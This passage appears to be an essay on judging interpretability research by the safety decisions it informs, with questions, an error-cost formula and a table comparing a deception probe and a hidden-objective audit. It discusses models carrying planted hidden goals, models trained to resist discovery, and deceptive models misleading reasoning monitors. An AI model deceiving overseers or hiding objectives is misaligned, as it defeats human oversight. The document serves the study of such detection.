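Higher scores don't establish that an explanation describes how the model works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. MIB's circuit score measures behavioural faithfulness. Its concept score comes closer to measuring explanatory faithfulness because it tests one intermediate step, but a sufficiently flexible method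 might control that step through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Unlike MIB, the steering benchmark AxBench compares interpretability methods with simpler ones. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods on AxBench. Researchers who want evidence about safety therefore need to combine MIB's careful measurement with baselines from outside interpretability and a task that matters for safety.

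### Six questions for any paper

The following questions combine these demands with the problems that appeared when researchers tested deception probes and other tools:

1. Which safety decision would the research change?
2. What does it assume about the model's internals, and did anyone test that assumption?
3. Does it beat the best simple method?
4. Does it hold on realistic models and new data?
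5. How costly are its errors?
6. Would it still work on a more capable model?

Asking whether research informs a safety decision is narrower than asking whether it is actionable. Orgad and colleagues also count research as actionable if it makes models perform better or cost less, which may do nothing for safety. A reader can check a paper by imagining two opposite results and writing down what a developer would do after each. If the developer would do the same thing either way, the research doesn't yet inform that decision.

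Some assumptions about internals apply to a whole research programme. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. They conjecture that people can, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If the principle is false, attempts to understand whole networks will fail, but a misuse probe could still work, because its developers only need a signal that reliably accompanies misuse.

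A comparison with a simple method is fair only if researchers put similar effort into both. If they spend months refining a probe and ten minutes writing a prompt, a narrow win for the probe is weak evidence that it is the better method. The comparison should also include the resources needed to run each method.

Neither Casper's main demands nor the checklist from Orgad and colleagues requires researchers to work out what errors would cost. Suppose a fraction *p* of responses are deceptive, and a detector misses a fraction *m* of these and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the honest ones. Ignoring the cost of running it and of reviewing true alarms, the detector is worth using when

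*p*(1 − *m*)*C*_miss > (1 − *p*)*fC*_false,

where *C*_miss is the harm from an undetected deception and *C*_false is the cost of a false alarm. With invented values of *p* = 1 in 10,000, *m* = 10% and *f* = 1%, a missed deception has to be about 111 times as costly as a false alarm. That is easy to satisfy if a false alarm means that someone spends a minute reading a transcript. It is much harder if each alarm shuts down an important service.

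Researchers can't be certain that their method will work on more capable models, but they can say which changes would make it fail, such as models writing less of their reasoning or getting better at recognising tests. Where possible, they should recreate these conditions with current models and measure how quickly the method's performance falls.

### Applying the questions to three works

The table applies the questions to three examples: a typical paper that only improves sparse autoencoder reconstruction, the 2025 deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, and the audit in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The answers and verdicts are editorial judgements that draw on the original work and later tests.

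| Question | Better reconstruction | Deception probe | Hidden-objective audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision would it change? | None that the researchers name | Whether to investigate a response or a model | Which tools and access to give auditors before a release |
| Was its main assumption tested? | No: a closer match may not give more useful features | Yes, and one direction did not cover every kind of deception | Partly: auditors found a planted goal, but natural goals may differ |
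| Does it beat simple methods? | Not tested | Not consistently | Unclear, because the successful teams also had training data |
| Does it hold on realistic models and new data? | Perhaps for reconstruction, but unknown for safety | It worked on a large model but failed on many new kinds of lies | Results vary with how researchers trained the model |
| How costly are its errors? | Low, unless an auditor treats the score as proof of a thorough search | High if the probe is the only check | High if a clean result leads to a release |
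| Would it work on a more capable model? | Unknown | Doubtful without new tests | The exercise can be repeated, but particular tools may fail |
| Verdict | Not yet evidence of progress on safety | Useful as one check among several | The best guide to a safety decision of the three |

The reconstruction paper gets the weakest verdict because its result wouldn't change what a developer does, though it might still be excellent technical work. The researchers could earn a better verdict by giving one group of auditors the old autoencoders and another group the new ones, then measuring which group finds a hidden goal more often. The test is worth running because natural language autoencoders sometimes became less useful as their reconstructions improved.

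The deception probe has a much clearer purpose, which helps explain why other researchers tested it so thoroughly. It detects unfamiliar lies poorly, so a developer could reasonably use it to decide which transcripts to read first, but not to show that a model is honest.

The audit does best because it tested an entire investigation, including the people who had to interpret the tools' results, and the organisers knew the right answer. Anthropic describes it as practice in auditing and a testbed for developing techniques. The audit is close to what Casper wanted from his trojan benchmark, but it uses a language model and a goal that matters more directly for alignment.

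Its main weakness is that the planted goal may have been unusually easy to find. Researchers have since tried 13 combinations of auditing tools on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Interpretability tools helped with models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, as the model in the original audit had. The same tools did not help with models trained on example transcripts or trained more thoroughly to resist discovery, and often made the results worse. Investigating agents with black-box tools had the highest success rates overall. Some tools could produce accurate hypotheses that the agents failed to use well, so testing a tool alone can exaggerate how much it would help an audit.

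### When the questions conflict

The strongest objection to judging research by the actions it enables, drawn from Bau's defence of curiosity, is that a field selecting for usefulness may discard the ideas it will later need most. For example, the account of MLP layers as memories would have failed the question about safety decisions in 2021, but researchers later built editing methods on it.

Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't want every paper to be immediately actionable. They expect the field as a whole to have more impact if it keeps track of what its findings enable. This is a good answer for a research director with a mixed portfolio, but it is a weaker defense for an individual researcher whose work isn't useful yet, as is Google DeepMind's similar reply to its critics.

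The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Bau recommends Schut and colleagues' work on AlphaZero, which Orgad and colleagues count as highly actionable because chess players used its findings. They disagree mainly about research that may never lead to a decision outside the field, such as work on what thinking or meaning is.

Potts adds a historical reason for patience. People considered number theory obscure before it became essential to encryption, and they long thought neural networks were a dead end. He therefore prefers to judge claims one at a time instead of dismissing whole areas. However, his examples include only fields that eventually succeeded. Estimating the chance that an obscure field will become useful also requires counting the fields that stayed obscure.

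Casper values exploratory work but thinks that it should not make up most of the field's effort and that researchers who do it should be able to explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical. If that explanation depends on a step nobody is working on, perhaps someone should work on it. This is a workable compromise because it requires less of researchers than naming a decision in advance but still rules out vague claims that understanding is always good for safety.

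Testing an assumption can also conflict with using a realistic model. MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right connections. Nobody has a known circuit like this for a frontier model, so researchers who work only on frontier models may be unable to tell a correct explanation from a convincing mistake. But results from small models, even when certain, may describe mechanisms that don't occur in large ones. It makes sense to use a small model to find a method's errors, then a large one to see whether the method is still useful.

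The hardest conflict is between beating simple methods today and still working on more capable models later. Imagine that a new detector catches 70% of a set of known lies without using the model's written reasoning, while a monitor that reads that reasoning catches 80%. Researchers who put deception first would probably keep working on the detector, because they expect deceptive models to mislead the monitor eventually. Gao would probably care less about the 70% than about whether the researchers can explain why the detector works, since the explanation might apply to very different models.

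Google DeepMind would look for a proxy task where success would make the team more confident about future models. The sceptics would ask why anyone should fund the weaker method now. Yogesh would worry that once researchers start comparing the two percentages, they will raise the detector's score without learning anything about the model.

Researchers could settle part of this disagreement by repeating the comparison on models that write progressively less of their reasoning, and by measuring how many of the monitor's misses the detector catches. If the detector still catches 70% when the monitor catches only 40%, it is worth developing even though the monitor performs better today. If both catch less as the written reasoning shrinks, the detector's independence from written text is less valuable than its supporters hoped.
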